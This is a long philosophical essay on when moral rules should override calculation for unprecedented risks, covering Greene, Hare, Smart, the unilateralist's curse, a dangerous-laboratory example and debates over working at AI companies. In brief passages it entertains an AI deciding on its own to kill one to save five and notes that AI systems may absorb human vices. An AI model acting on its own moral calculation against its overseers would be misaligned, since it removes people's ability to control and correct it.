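Greene also has a narrower argument that doesn't require him to identify an irrelevant feature behind each intuition. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is the manual mode, which takes more effort but can adapt to new situations.

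In a longer 2014 paper with the same main title, Greene argued that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. According to Dale's account of it, this can happen in three ways. People may inherit a fear of snakes from ancestors who had to avoid them, learn a fear of guns from their culture without ever being shot, or learn from their own burns to be careful with a hot stove. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it, and he suspects that climate change, terrorism and global poverty are all unfamiliar in this sense. He thinks we should trust conscious reasoning more than gut reactions on such problems. Since he believes constraint judgements come from gut reactions and consequentialist ones from reasoning, he concludes we should lean towards consequentialism.

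The argument that an intuition's origin discredits it is strongest for disasters that have never happened. Trial and error can only improve people's reactions if they make mistakes, survive them and notice what went wrong. People have been able to do this with plagues, but they could not do it with human extinction.

Rare disasters also teach very slowly. Suppose a country approves 100 programmes like the laboratory, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance that all of them go well is

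0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If the true risk were 1 in 200, the break-even point, the chance would be

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

In both cases the public would most likely see 100 successes and come to feel that such programmes are safe. They could learn little from that experience about whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or five times as high.

Dale objects that Greene has no usable standard for judging whether a problem is familiar. Driving is new to a learner, but she already knows how to judge distances and has spent years in the passenger seat. The daughter of two climate scientists may have thought about climate change all her life, while her friend has hardly considered it. Dale also doubts that people could measure how familiar they are with a problem. And it is hard to know whether someone's experience was adequate without already knowing whether the reactions it produced are good.

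These are real problems for issues such as abortion or financial regulation, which most people have discussed and some have dealt with first-hand, but they matter less for a catastrophe without precedent. Dale treats having thought about an issue as a form of familiarity, but Greene trusts automatic responses only where experience has corrected them. People can read about nuclear war for decades without finding out whether their feelings about it are sound.

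Greene's conclusion in favour of consequentialism is harder to defend, because people can also reach deontological conclusions by slow, explicit reasoning. Johann Frick, for example, used expected values to defend his contractualist view about the three vaccines. Someone who distrusts quick feelings about the laboratory could reason as Frick does and still end up with a rule about what each person may reasonably reject.

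People have also had little practice at reasoning consciously about unprecedented disasters. An analyst who puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 may never learn that it was 1 in 100, whereas an engineer who miscalculates the strength of a bridge will find out when it cracks. But other people can inspect the steps of the analyst's reasoning, compare it with records of smaller leaks and check how her estimate changes if an assumption is wrong. That is a good reason to prefer her reasoning to a hunch about the same probability, though her estimate may still be inaccurate.

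### How bad extinction would be

Intuitions about outcomes also run into difficulty at this scale. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would prevent all the lives that could follow.

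In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies of how ordinary people make this comparison, with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and British universities. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They also judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Fewer than a quarter of those who read the standard version agreed with Parfit that the step from near-extinction to extinction was greater.

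The majority had not necessarily made a mistake. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. If only people now alive count, the first 6.4 billion deaths are four times as bad as the further 1.6 billion. Calling the majority's answer wrong requires assuming that it matters whether future people get to exist, which many philosophers dispute.

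But their answers also depended heavily on how the researchers described the case. The proportion who found extinction uniquely bad rose to nearly half when the species was zebras, and to about the same level when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers explicitly asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. Most participants found extinction uniquely bad when they read that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future.

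Some of these changes are reasonable. Losing a wonderful future is worse than losing a mediocre one, and sterilisation removes most of the immediate deaths from the comparison. The effect of the reminder is more worrying for anyone who relies on a first impression of how bad an outcome would be. Extinction has long-term consequences whether or not participants are reminded of them, so at least some participants seem to have answered without considering what extinction would prevent. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering.

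Consequentialists therefore can't avoid the problem of unfamiliarity by ignoring their feelings about right and wrong. They still have to decide how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for most people to die. If they answer by intuition, they rely on the same unpractised reactions they distrust in the priest. They can try to reason it out, but their answer will depend on moral premises such as the value of future lives.

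The priest's rule about consent comes from ordinary life, so the novelty of the disaster doesn't discredit it. But he has no practice in judging whether 50,000 lives are enough to override the rule, so he needs an argument for saying they are not, just as the analyst needs one for saying they are.

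## How a justified rule can mislead in a particular case

The priest thinks it is wrong in itself to gamble with people's lives without their consent. Other people follow the same rule because they expect anyone who decides such cases by adding up lives to make harmful mistakes, and they think a simple prohibition gives better results in the long run. They can admit that the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer and still think people should follow it. When they consider the laboratory, they have to decide what to do, and what to believe about the danger, without knowing whether the rule is wrong in this case.

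### Two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare set out the best-known two-level view in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles from their upbringing, such as not stealing or breaking promises. At the critical level, they put their moral feelings aside and choose the principles that will do most to satisfy everyone's preferences.

To show why people need both levels, Hare imagined an archangel who knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias. The archangel could always work out the best act and would not need rules. A person at the other extreme cannot think critically and has to rely on rules for everything. Real people are somewhere in between. A laboratory director might spend a quiet afternoon deciding that nobody should ever enter the containment area alone. If, at two in the morning, she is tired, a colleague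 is late and a sample is spoiling, she will probably do better to follow that rule than to ask whether she needs it that night.

Hare thought people should return to the critical level when their principles conflict or when a case is very unusual. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that simple rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would need critical thinking very frequently. In the laboratory case, a rule against endangering people without their consent conflicts with a rule to save lives, and hardly anyone has faced such a choice before. Hare's advice therefore seems to require the director to do the calculation she hoped to avoid.

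In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives a more suspicious account of why people need rules. He suggests that humans evolved to seize power in the sincere belief that they were helping the group, and then to use it for themselves, which he calls running on "corrupted hardware". People with such brains can't trust their feeling that everybody would benefit if they cheated their way into power, so Yudkowsky recommends a rule against cheating to seize power even when it would help the tribe. He words it this strongly because, if the rule covered only cases where cheating *seemed* helpful, people would reply that in their case it really was.

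Yudkowsky imagines using the same idea to answer the footbridge dilemma, by saying that a human being can never be certain enough that killing one person will save five. But he admits that this would be a dodge, because people do sometimes have to make such choices. Any legal system, for example, implicitly sets how many innocent people may go to prison so that the guilty do too.

### Rules that are right in themselves

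Hare complained about "intuitionists", philosophers who treat everyday principles and the feelings that go with them as the basis of morality. In his review of Hare's *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel explains that Hare thought these principles came from something else and that people could justify or criticise them only at the critical level. The priest would be one of Hare's intuitionists, because he doesn't think his rule needs further justification by its results.

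The priest and a follower of Hare may behave the same way for years, but different things would change their minds. Suppose long records showed that laboratories operating without public consent had prevented far more deaths than they had caused, and that their directors' forecasts had been accurate. The follower of Hare would then have a good reason to relax the rule, but the priest would not, because he never claimed that the rule saved lives.

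Yudkowsky and the priest also disagree about who needs the rule. The priest would object to pushing the man off the footbridge whoever made the calculation. Yudkowsky says he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI, with no better option, judged it right to push him. He expected such a system to be free of the human tendency to be corrupt, because that tendency is a product of biological evolution. He wrote this before companies trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, and it now seems less safe to assume that a machine won't pick up human vices.

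Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen, and would need a rule telling them to go ahead even when the harm seemed too great. On his view, the right rule depends on which mistakes people tend to make, so a rule of caution is wrong for people who are already too cautious.

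### Error rates and costs

Whether a rule does better than calculation depends on how often each goes wrong and how much the mistakes cost. Suppose a woman can either follow a rule or work out each case for herself, with these results:

| Method | Mistakes in 100 decisions | Cost of each mistake | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the rule | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Calculating each time | 4 | 5 | 20 |

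She makes fewer mistakes by calculating, but she should follow the rule because its mistakes do much less harm. Dangerous projects plausibly fit this pattern. Wrongly refusing a project usually means losing something useful, while a bad calculation may cause a disaster. But the rule is wrong in one case in ten. If somebody shows her that a particular refusal was a mistake, she can't defend it by pointing out that the rule is good on average.

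She would not do better by following the rule except when her calculation tells her to break it. Suppose she correctly spots all ten cases where the rule fails, and her four mistakes are all cases where she wrongly wants to break it. She will then want to break the rule 14 times and be right ten times, or about 71% of the time. She gains 10 from the ten good exceptions and loses 20 from the four bad ones. Because a bad exception loses five times as much as a good one gains, she should make an exception only if the chance that it is a good one is above five in six, or about 83%. She should therefore often keep to the rule even when her calculation is probably right.

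The same reasoning applies to the laboratory. On balance, approving the programme would save 40,000 lives if the official risk of 1 in 1,000 is right, but lose 150,000 if the true risk is 1 in 50. An inspector who thinks one of these figures must be correct should approve the programme only if she is at least 79% sure of the official one. If she is 75% sure, she should refuse, even though she thinks the directors are probably right.

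However, the inspector reached this answer by calculating. Someone who fully accounts for doubts about her own figures will often be as cautious as the rule would make her. The rule is most useful to people who know they are likely to forget or underestimate those doubts.

The psychologists William Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that researchers had been too quick to treat calculation as the better method. An experimenter can declare that pushing the man will save five people, but in real life people can foresee consequences clearly only in a narrow range of cases. Outside that range, Bennis and his colleagues argued, nobody has shown that calculating produces the best results, and following a moral rule may sometimes work better.

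An unprecedented pandemic is well outside that range, so their argument gives the director a good reason to distrust her calculation but much less reason to trust the rule. Bennis and his colleagues saw different ways of deciding as adaptations to different environments, and rules about consent come from ordinary life. Nobody knows the error rate of either method for risks to 10 million people. A defender of the rule has to argue that its mistakes, each of which leads to 40,000 deaths in the laboratory's case, will probably do less harm than mistakes in calculation.

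### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a problem. When any one of several people can start something that affects everyone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them.

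They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the person who most overestimates the value of an item tends to win it and pay too much. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose ten laboratories could each run the same dangerous project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one will run it is

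1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%. To bring this back down to 5%, each laboratory would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5%. A standard of care that is good enough for a single laboratory is therefore much too low when there are ten.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants what is best for all, and people are as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. So the curse, unlike Yudkowsky's corrupted hardware, can arise when nobody is selfish, careless or biased. Even a director who has honestly examined her motives and found nothing wrong with them has a reason to hold back.

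Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could do this by letting a single member of the group decide. Even an arbitrary choice of member, such as the tallest director, would reduce the chance of a mistake from 40% to 5%, though it would be hard to persuade the others to accept it. A majority vote would do better still. If the ten laboratories' errors were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly approve the project would be about 3 in a million.

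That last figure is much too optimistic for real laboratories, whose staff read the same journals and use the same models of how a pathogen spreads. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the vote would have a 5% chance of going wrong, the same as a single laboratory's decision. But then the curse would not exist either, because no laboratory would approve what another had rejected.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone the project affects might need a vote, since two directors who outvote a third may still impose a risk on millions of people who object. They add that a vote among those able to run the project could be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have built a laboratory. The priest would support a wider vote for a different reason, because he cares about consent as well as accuracy.

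The curse can also block good projects. Suppose ten government agencies can each veto a safe and useful programme, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. The chance that at least one will block it is 40%. In that case the agencies should be slower to use their vetoes. The argument therefore supports restraint in acting alone, whether to start a project or to stop one, and doesn't favour caution about technology in general.

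### Does history support acting alone?

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse did some good by counteracting that deference.

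The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty and fear of punishment, and that adding another would slow progress in every field. It gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The post recommends that anyone who wants to stop a project argue from the specific harm the project might do.

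This is good advice for most of science, but Semmelweis's case is a poor guide for a laboratory director. If he had been wrong about handwashing, his colleagues would have wasted some soap and could have stopped. A director who is wrong about a pathogen may be unable to correct the mistake, and the other nine laboratories can't undo her decision.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) better explains when the curse matters. Someone who discovers a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because many later tests will look for them. The danger is greater where no such safeguards exist, and Armstrong names rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies as the clearest cases. Experts have little data on rare disasters and must rely on models, so their estimates differ widely and the most optimistic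 one is further from the truth.

Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged it, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Scientists developed those tools for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to suppose they work when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster.

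### Refusing to act without raising the estimate

A director who accepts a rule against acting alone has a good reason not to start the programme, but the rule gives her no reason to think the programme is more dangerous. If she believed yesterday that the risk was 1 in 1,000, and today she decides that no single laboratory should take such a risk, her estimate should still be 1 in 1,000. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", and a commenter on the forum post suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

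The other directors also need her honest figure. Suppose all ten privately put the risk at 1 in 1,000, but each reports 1 in 100 because that seems more responsible. The group will believe that ten independent assessments agree on 1 in 100, or 100,000 expected deaths, and will reject a programme that none of them thought was that dangerous. They would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because agreement between independent assessments is normally strong evidence.

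The facts that support a rule can sometimes be evidence about the danger, although the rule itself is not. Suppose the director supports a rule of restraint because earlier laboratories underestimated their risks by a factor of three on average. She should correct her figure from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, unless she has already allowed for this error. Expected deaths rise to 30,000, so the programme would still save 20,000 lives on balance. She may refuse the programme because of the rule, but she can't use the laboratories' past errors to justify an estimate of 1 in 100.

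Disagreement between laboratories can also be evidence. Suppose that half of all such projects are dangerous and that each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging a project in either direction. When the director judges her project safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 5%. If she then learns that one other laboratory independently judged it dangerous, the two judgements cancel out and her estimate should return to 50%. But if she learns only that nine other laboratories are considering the project, without learning what they think, her estimate should stay at 5%.

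She may still have to refuse. If any of the other nine approves the project, it will go ahead whatever she does. Her decision makes a difference only if all nine have judged the project dangerous, and in that case it almost certainly is. So she should refuse even though she believes there is a 95% chance that the project is safe. This assumes that the others act on their own judgements. If all ten refused for the same reason, nobody would ever run a safe project, and they would do better to vote.

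Most people find it hard to follow a rule without letting it bias their estimate of the consequences. Because of moral coherence, someone who refuses the programme tends to believe that it would have ended in disaster anyway, just as Liu and Ditto's participants changed their beliefs about the effects of the death penalty after reading moral essays.

Other people may also punish her for being accurate. If she says publicly that the risk is only 1 in 1,000, supporters of the programme will quote her, and her allies may suspect that she is about to give in. She may feel that a slightly higher number would protect a good rule. On his two-level view, Hare wanted people to have firm moral habits, since a rule they dropped at the first doubt would be useless. But someone with a firm habit of refusing may feel disloyal when she admits how strong the case against refusing is.

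She can make the separation easier by writing down her estimate and the evidence for it before she considers whether the programme is permissible. She can also ask someone who doesn't share her rule to check the estimate. If new air filters reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, she should be willing to say so while still refusing. Her refusal need not be stubborn, because one safer building doesn't show that laboratories in general have become good judges of their own projects. If many laboratories became safer and their forecasts proved accurate, a two-level theorist would have to reconsider the rule.

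### Rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart (1956) argues that it is absurd to follow a rule after finding out that it gives the wrong answer. He imagines a rule that leads to the best results in 99% of cases, and agrees that people should follow it if they have no time to think or can't be impartial. But if someone has worked out the consequences, knows that her calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking the rule will prevent misery, Smart considers obeying it "superstitious rule-worship".

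Smart compares her to sailors who navigate with an almanac that gives the right position 99% of the time. They would be sensible to use it if the full calculation took too long. But if they did the calculation, were sure it was correct and found that it disagreed with the almanac, they would be foolish to steer by the almanac. He imagines sailors who revere the almanac so much that they throw overboard anyone who mentions calculating.

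Smart's later essay in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973) makes a similar charge against some deontologists, that their principles must sometimes lead to avoidable misery. The priest can simply deny Smart's assumption that rules are for preventing misery. The charge is more troubling for people who follow the rule because of its results, since they agree with Smart about what matters.

Their best answer is that Smart's sailor knows her calculation is right, and real people lack that information. The director knows only that her calculation seems right, and it would seem equally right if she were biased. Smart accepts much of this. He says that a man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust ordinary morality. He also agrees that a navigator who often makes mistakes should stick to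 the almanac. So Smart and Yudkowsky disagree less about principle than about how often people can trust their own calculations.

Smart was more confident about public decisions. He thought the hydrogen bomb was a greater danger to humanity than divorce, and that utilitarian reasoning made good sense in international relations. But public officials can be biased too. A minister who has spent years on a weapons programme has as much reason to exaggerate its benefits as the unhappy husband has to exaggerate his misery, and her staff can produce figures to support her. One advantage of public decisions is that opponents can demand to see those figures.

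If the programme goes ahead, the director gets the grant and perhaps a prize, while nearly all the danger falls on strangers. In the earlier example, a woman wanted to break her rule 14 times and was right in 10 of those cases. If self-interest doubled her mistaken exceptions from four to eight, she would feel just as sure as before but be right in only 10 of 18 cases, and the losses from her mistakes would be four times the gains from the good exceptions.

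Refusals can also be self-serving. A health minister may expect the newspapers to blame her for a leak, but not for deaths that a vaccine would have prevented. A rival laboratory may raise concerns about public consent only when its competitor applies for a licence. The rule "when in doubt, refuse" is convenient for people in these positions, so their refusals need as much checking as the director's enthusiasm.

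### Recognising an exception in advance

If a rule allows no exceptions, some refusals to break it will lead to many deaths and achieve nothing. But the rule can't restrain people who may break it whenever their calculations favour doing so. A sensible compromise is to decide what would count as an exception before anyone wants one. The criteria must be more specific than "unusual cases", because directors of ambitious projects tend to think their own case is unusual.

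A good sign of a real exception is that the reason for the rule no longer applies. The rule against acting alone exists because one laboratory may be too optimistic. If all ten laboratories have examined the programme independently and agree that it should go ahead, that reason mostly no longer applies. A rule about consent has a different purpose, so the laboratories' agreement would not satisfy it.

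The benefits should also be large enough to survive a bad mistake in the estimate. The laboratory's original programme fails this test, since it stops being worthwhile if the risk is more than five times the official figure. Now suppose that a natural epidemic has begun, and the programme's expected benefit is 5 million lives. The break-even risk is then

5,000,000/10,000,000 = 0.5,

so the official figure could be too low by a factor of almost 500 and the programme would still save lives on average. Someone who gave extra weight to the deaths it caused, as in a weighted constraint, might also accept it. The director would still need someone else to confirm the size of the epidemic, since she could exaggerate the benefit as easily as she could underestimate the risk.

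The people who decide whether the conditions hold should gain nothing from the answer. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for continuing the research. No laboratory could restart early by deciding that its experiments were safe. But the people at the conference were largely scientists with an interest in the research, so Asilomar is a better example of collective decision-making than of neutral judgement.

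A regulator can also count the exceptions people claim. Suppose a rule goes wrong about one time in ten, and a laboratory with typical projects claims an exception for half of them. At least four in five of those claims must be false, even if the regulator can't yet tell which.

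## The dispute over supporting companies that build dangerous AI

Some people work for companies that are building advanced AI even though they think it may kill everyone. Others with the same fear think nobody should work for these companies, fund them or praise them. Several of those who work for them agree that no company should take such a risk, but claim an exception for themselves on the grounds that other companies will take it anyway.

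### Alexander's search for a rule

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander starts from the view that people should try to improve the world except where this breaks a hard-and-fast rule, such as the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone who wants to kill a bad leader may be wrong about the results. Even if he is right, far more people think they can forecast such results than actually can, so it is safest if they all refrain, including the few good forecasters.

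Alexander asks whether a similar rule forbids helping the least irresponsible AI company to win the race. Suppose the worst company is 90% likely to destroy the world and a rival is 80% likely to do something almost as bad. Supporting the rival seems a little like endorsing evil. He mentions a Twitter poll asking whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. People who work with the companies worry, in turn, that campaigners for a pause may need vapid slogans and allies they can't control, including some violent ones.

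He first tries the rule that people should act as if everyone were going to follow their example. This forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, which would end war if every country did the same but would be disastrous if only Ukraine did it.

His second attempt is a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine may keep its army, because other countries have armies. An assassin is still in the wrong, because assassination is rare and the authorities punish it. But people who want to break a norm will look for signs that it has stopped working. For instance, there have been several attempts on Donald Trump's life, but Alexander does not think they entitle Republicans to retaliate. He suspects that people need common sense to tell when a norm has really failed.

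The second rule is also too lenient. Alexander could exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog to attract donations. Plenty of people mildly mislead readers online, so no working norm forbids it, but it still seems wrong. He therefore adds that a person may break a rule others ignore only if keeping it would mean cooperating with an enemy who doesn't cooperate in return. Ukraine meets this condition, but an honest blogger doesn't, because the dishonest ones aren't attacking him in particular and he can carry on without copying them. Alexander thinks that even losing 10% of his subscribers to them wouldn't justify copying them, but he doesn't know what percentage would.

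AI companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so any norm against supporting them seems to have broken down. He also sees no other group that is holding back and would lose out if people supported the most responsible company. He concludes that these supporters are not breaking a rule, and neither are the campaigners, since practically everyone uses mass politics. But he admits that the same reasoning would excuse a slightly less brutal camp guard. Refusing that job requires acting as if everyone would follow the same rule, even while knowing they won't, but that principle makes it hard to explain why Ukraine shouldn't disarm.

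Alexander seems to have a way to avoid excusing the guard, but he doesn't use it. For the companies, he asks mainly whether the norm has broken down. He drops the condition that made it wrong to exaggerate on his blog, which is that breaking a norm is excusable only if keeping it would mean losing to an enemy. A man who refuses to be a guard doesn't lose to an enemy. Somebody else takes the job, and the prisoners suffer a little more. With the condition restored, the guard has no excuse, but neither does an engineer who joins an AI company, because she too could refuse without an enemy defeating her. The company has a better claim than she does, since a rival could take its customers and influence if it stopped. Alexander might reply that everyone, including the engineer, loses if the worst company wins. But the prisoners also lose if the worst guards get all the jobs, so this reply would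 excuse the guard too.

Ukraine's army also differs in that it fights invaders, whereas a guard harms prisoners and a company that builds a dangerous AI endangers billions of people, none of whom have attacked anyone. Someone can think that a country may shoot invading soldiers and still deny that it may massacre a neutral country's villagers on the grounds that the invaders would have done so anyway.

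### What the employee believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a forum reply to Alexander, argues that whether a person breaks a moral rule depends on what she thinks she is doing. A guest breaks his host's rule against destroying things if he smashes a glass on purpose, but not if he drops it by accident. On this view, an engineer would break a rule against supporting a dangerous company only if she believed the company was likely to do great harm. A critic who thinks she has underestimated the danger should tell her so, instead of accusing her of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critic's beliefs.

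One commenter objected that people use rules to coordinate despite disagreeing, so a rule has to apply even to someone who thinks it gives the wrong answer. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" would lose its force if people added exceptions for good intentions. The reply was that people already understand it as a rule against murder, since they drive even though they might kill someone.

Under this view, an engineer who has studied the arguments and thinks extinction very unlikely does not break the rule. But the view also has the awkward result that an employee who takes the risk seriously and works to reduce it may be breaking the rule, while a colleague who has never thought about the risk is not.

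Employees who don't expect their work to do harm may still be at fault for not thinking about it. In a 2025 discussion under Nate Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, an Anthropic employee called Drake argued that taking a job at an AI company usually breaks no moral rule, because the staff don't believe the company will do the harm that critics expect. A commenter replied that ignorance of the consequences doesn't always remove responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be swindling its customers, the commenter said, ought to help the people whose lives his work ruined.

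A duty to help afterwards doesn't show that the employee acted badly, since an honest clerk could owe the victims something too. Negligence is a more serious charge, and Drake accepted that it could fairly apply to many people at AI companies. Like the laboratory director who never opened the safety report, they have a warning available to them, because the heads of their own companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. It is less clear how much they must read before they may reject the warning. Someone who studies the arguments and finds them weak may be wrong, but she isn't negligent just because the critics are confident.

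### Whether laboratory staff are evil

Soares, who leads campaigns to halt superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), had urged people to voice their fears about AI without embarrassment. Another participant, apparently the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, wanted them to go further and "morally stigmatize" the people who build and fund it. He thought critics who won't call people evil for doing evil things look like hypocrites who don't believe their own warnings. He later pointed out that the campaigns against slavery and landmines had relied on stigma.

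A commenter who had protested outside AI companies agreed that working there should carry a stigma, but he distinguished doing evil from being evil. He thought the staff were probably taking part in an atrocity, though many of them might behave well in other circumstances. He was also afraid of being wrong, because he couldn't just apologise and move on after helping to make someone an outcast.

Another commenter brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised much of the Holocaust, and an OpenAI researcher objected. He worked on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and said he did so because he took the risk seriously. He refused to discuss comparisons with Nazis. Someone else replied that if the risk is anywhere near as large as many people there believed, the staff are committing the greatest atrocity in history. That commenter said he respected only those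 employees who accept that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm.

Drake thought "evil" was inaccurate. Most of his colleagues seemed to him to fall somewhere between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. He thought doing their work took less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company. Someone, apparently Miller again, replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion.

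That comparison is about how much harm the work might do, which is a poor guide to the worker's character. A nurse who mixes up two bottles may kill more people than a poisoner. The Stanford entry on virtue warned against crediting someone with a virtue because of a single act, and a job title is hardly better evidence of a vice. The protester's distinction therefore seems right. Critics who accept it can still say that the work is terrible, which is the claim Miller most wanted them to make.

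Drake worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, and he put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at about 25%. Suppose his work does as much good if he is right as it does harm if he is wrong. On a simple count of lives he should carry on. But someone who gives more than three times as much weight to the harm he causes as to the harm he prevents should tell him to stop, because

0.75 = 3 × 0.25.

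Drake and that critic could agree on every number.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He made the move despite thinking that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species", and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

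Carlsmith doesn't think that medical or economic benefits justify the danger at present. He thinks the only justification that could work is that someone else will develop superintelligence anyway. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would stop every company, and he supports efforts to bring that about. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone. He says some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever others do, so they would not respond to Anthropic's example. This is his answer to the argument that each company ought to follow the policy it wants them all to follow.

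He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for instance by studying frightening behaviour in its models and sharing the results, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he wouldn't treat that as decisive against working there. Working for a harmful company is normally harmful, because employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but a particular job can be an exception. He treats whether such a job is morally permissible as a further question. He doesn't give a full argument about it, but reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, such as the Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work where they do.

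On the point critics object to most strongly, Carlsmith relies on an intuition, as they do. His may be sound, but he formed it about people he knows, and thinking well of someone makes it easy to approve of their choices. A better test would be his opinion of a stranger who does the same work at a company he distrusts. He partly applies this test when he says he knows of safety researchers who seem right to work at organisations he considers worse than Anthropic.

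He also worried that his move would make the public trust Anthropic too much, which is the usual objection to praising such a company. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, and listed several things he disliked about the company, such as its former use of secret agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. He accepted that his move still endorsed Anthropic to some extent, because he would be less comfortable working for some of its rivals.

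Readers disagreed about whether this was candour or rationalisation. One commenter thought the post read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to take the job. Another replied that he had weighed the same considerations differently. That is fair, since listing the objections to your own decision doesn't show that you know it is wrong. The first commenter also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the companies, for example by lobbying for a treaty. Carlsmith had considered working for restraint from outside, and argued that a company can promote it too, by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he declined to explain how he had compared this job with his other options, so readers can't check the comparison his decision largely depends on.

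Others asked why someone who would help shape Claude should accept shares in Anthropic, when he might find reasons for the company to stop. He answered that he would take them for now and keep thinking about it. He mentioned the donations he could make, but also his own security and his family.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The argument that others will build it anyway makes a prediction, so people can work out what it requires. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company has a 40% chance of being first, the overall risk is

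0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%.

Without the careful company it would be 30%, so its founders can claim to have lowered the risk by 6 percentage points. But another competitor makes everyone hurry. If the extra pressure raises both risks by a third, to 20% and 40%, the total becomes

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%,

and the world would have been safer without the company. The balance tips once the pressure raises the risks by more than a quarter. Nobody has measured that effect, and the founders have a strong interest in thinking it small.

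*What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research apparently by Richard Ngo, who worked at Google's DeepMind and then at OpenAI, adds that the "someone else" was often another safety researcher. Its author suspects that the team behind ChatGPT launched it because they expected others to launch something similar. But the two groups most likely to do so also claimed to care about safety and were using the same excuse. Even if each group was right about the other two, all three could have done better by agreeing to wait. Carlsmith's answer about determined competitors applies only to those who would have refused such an agreement.

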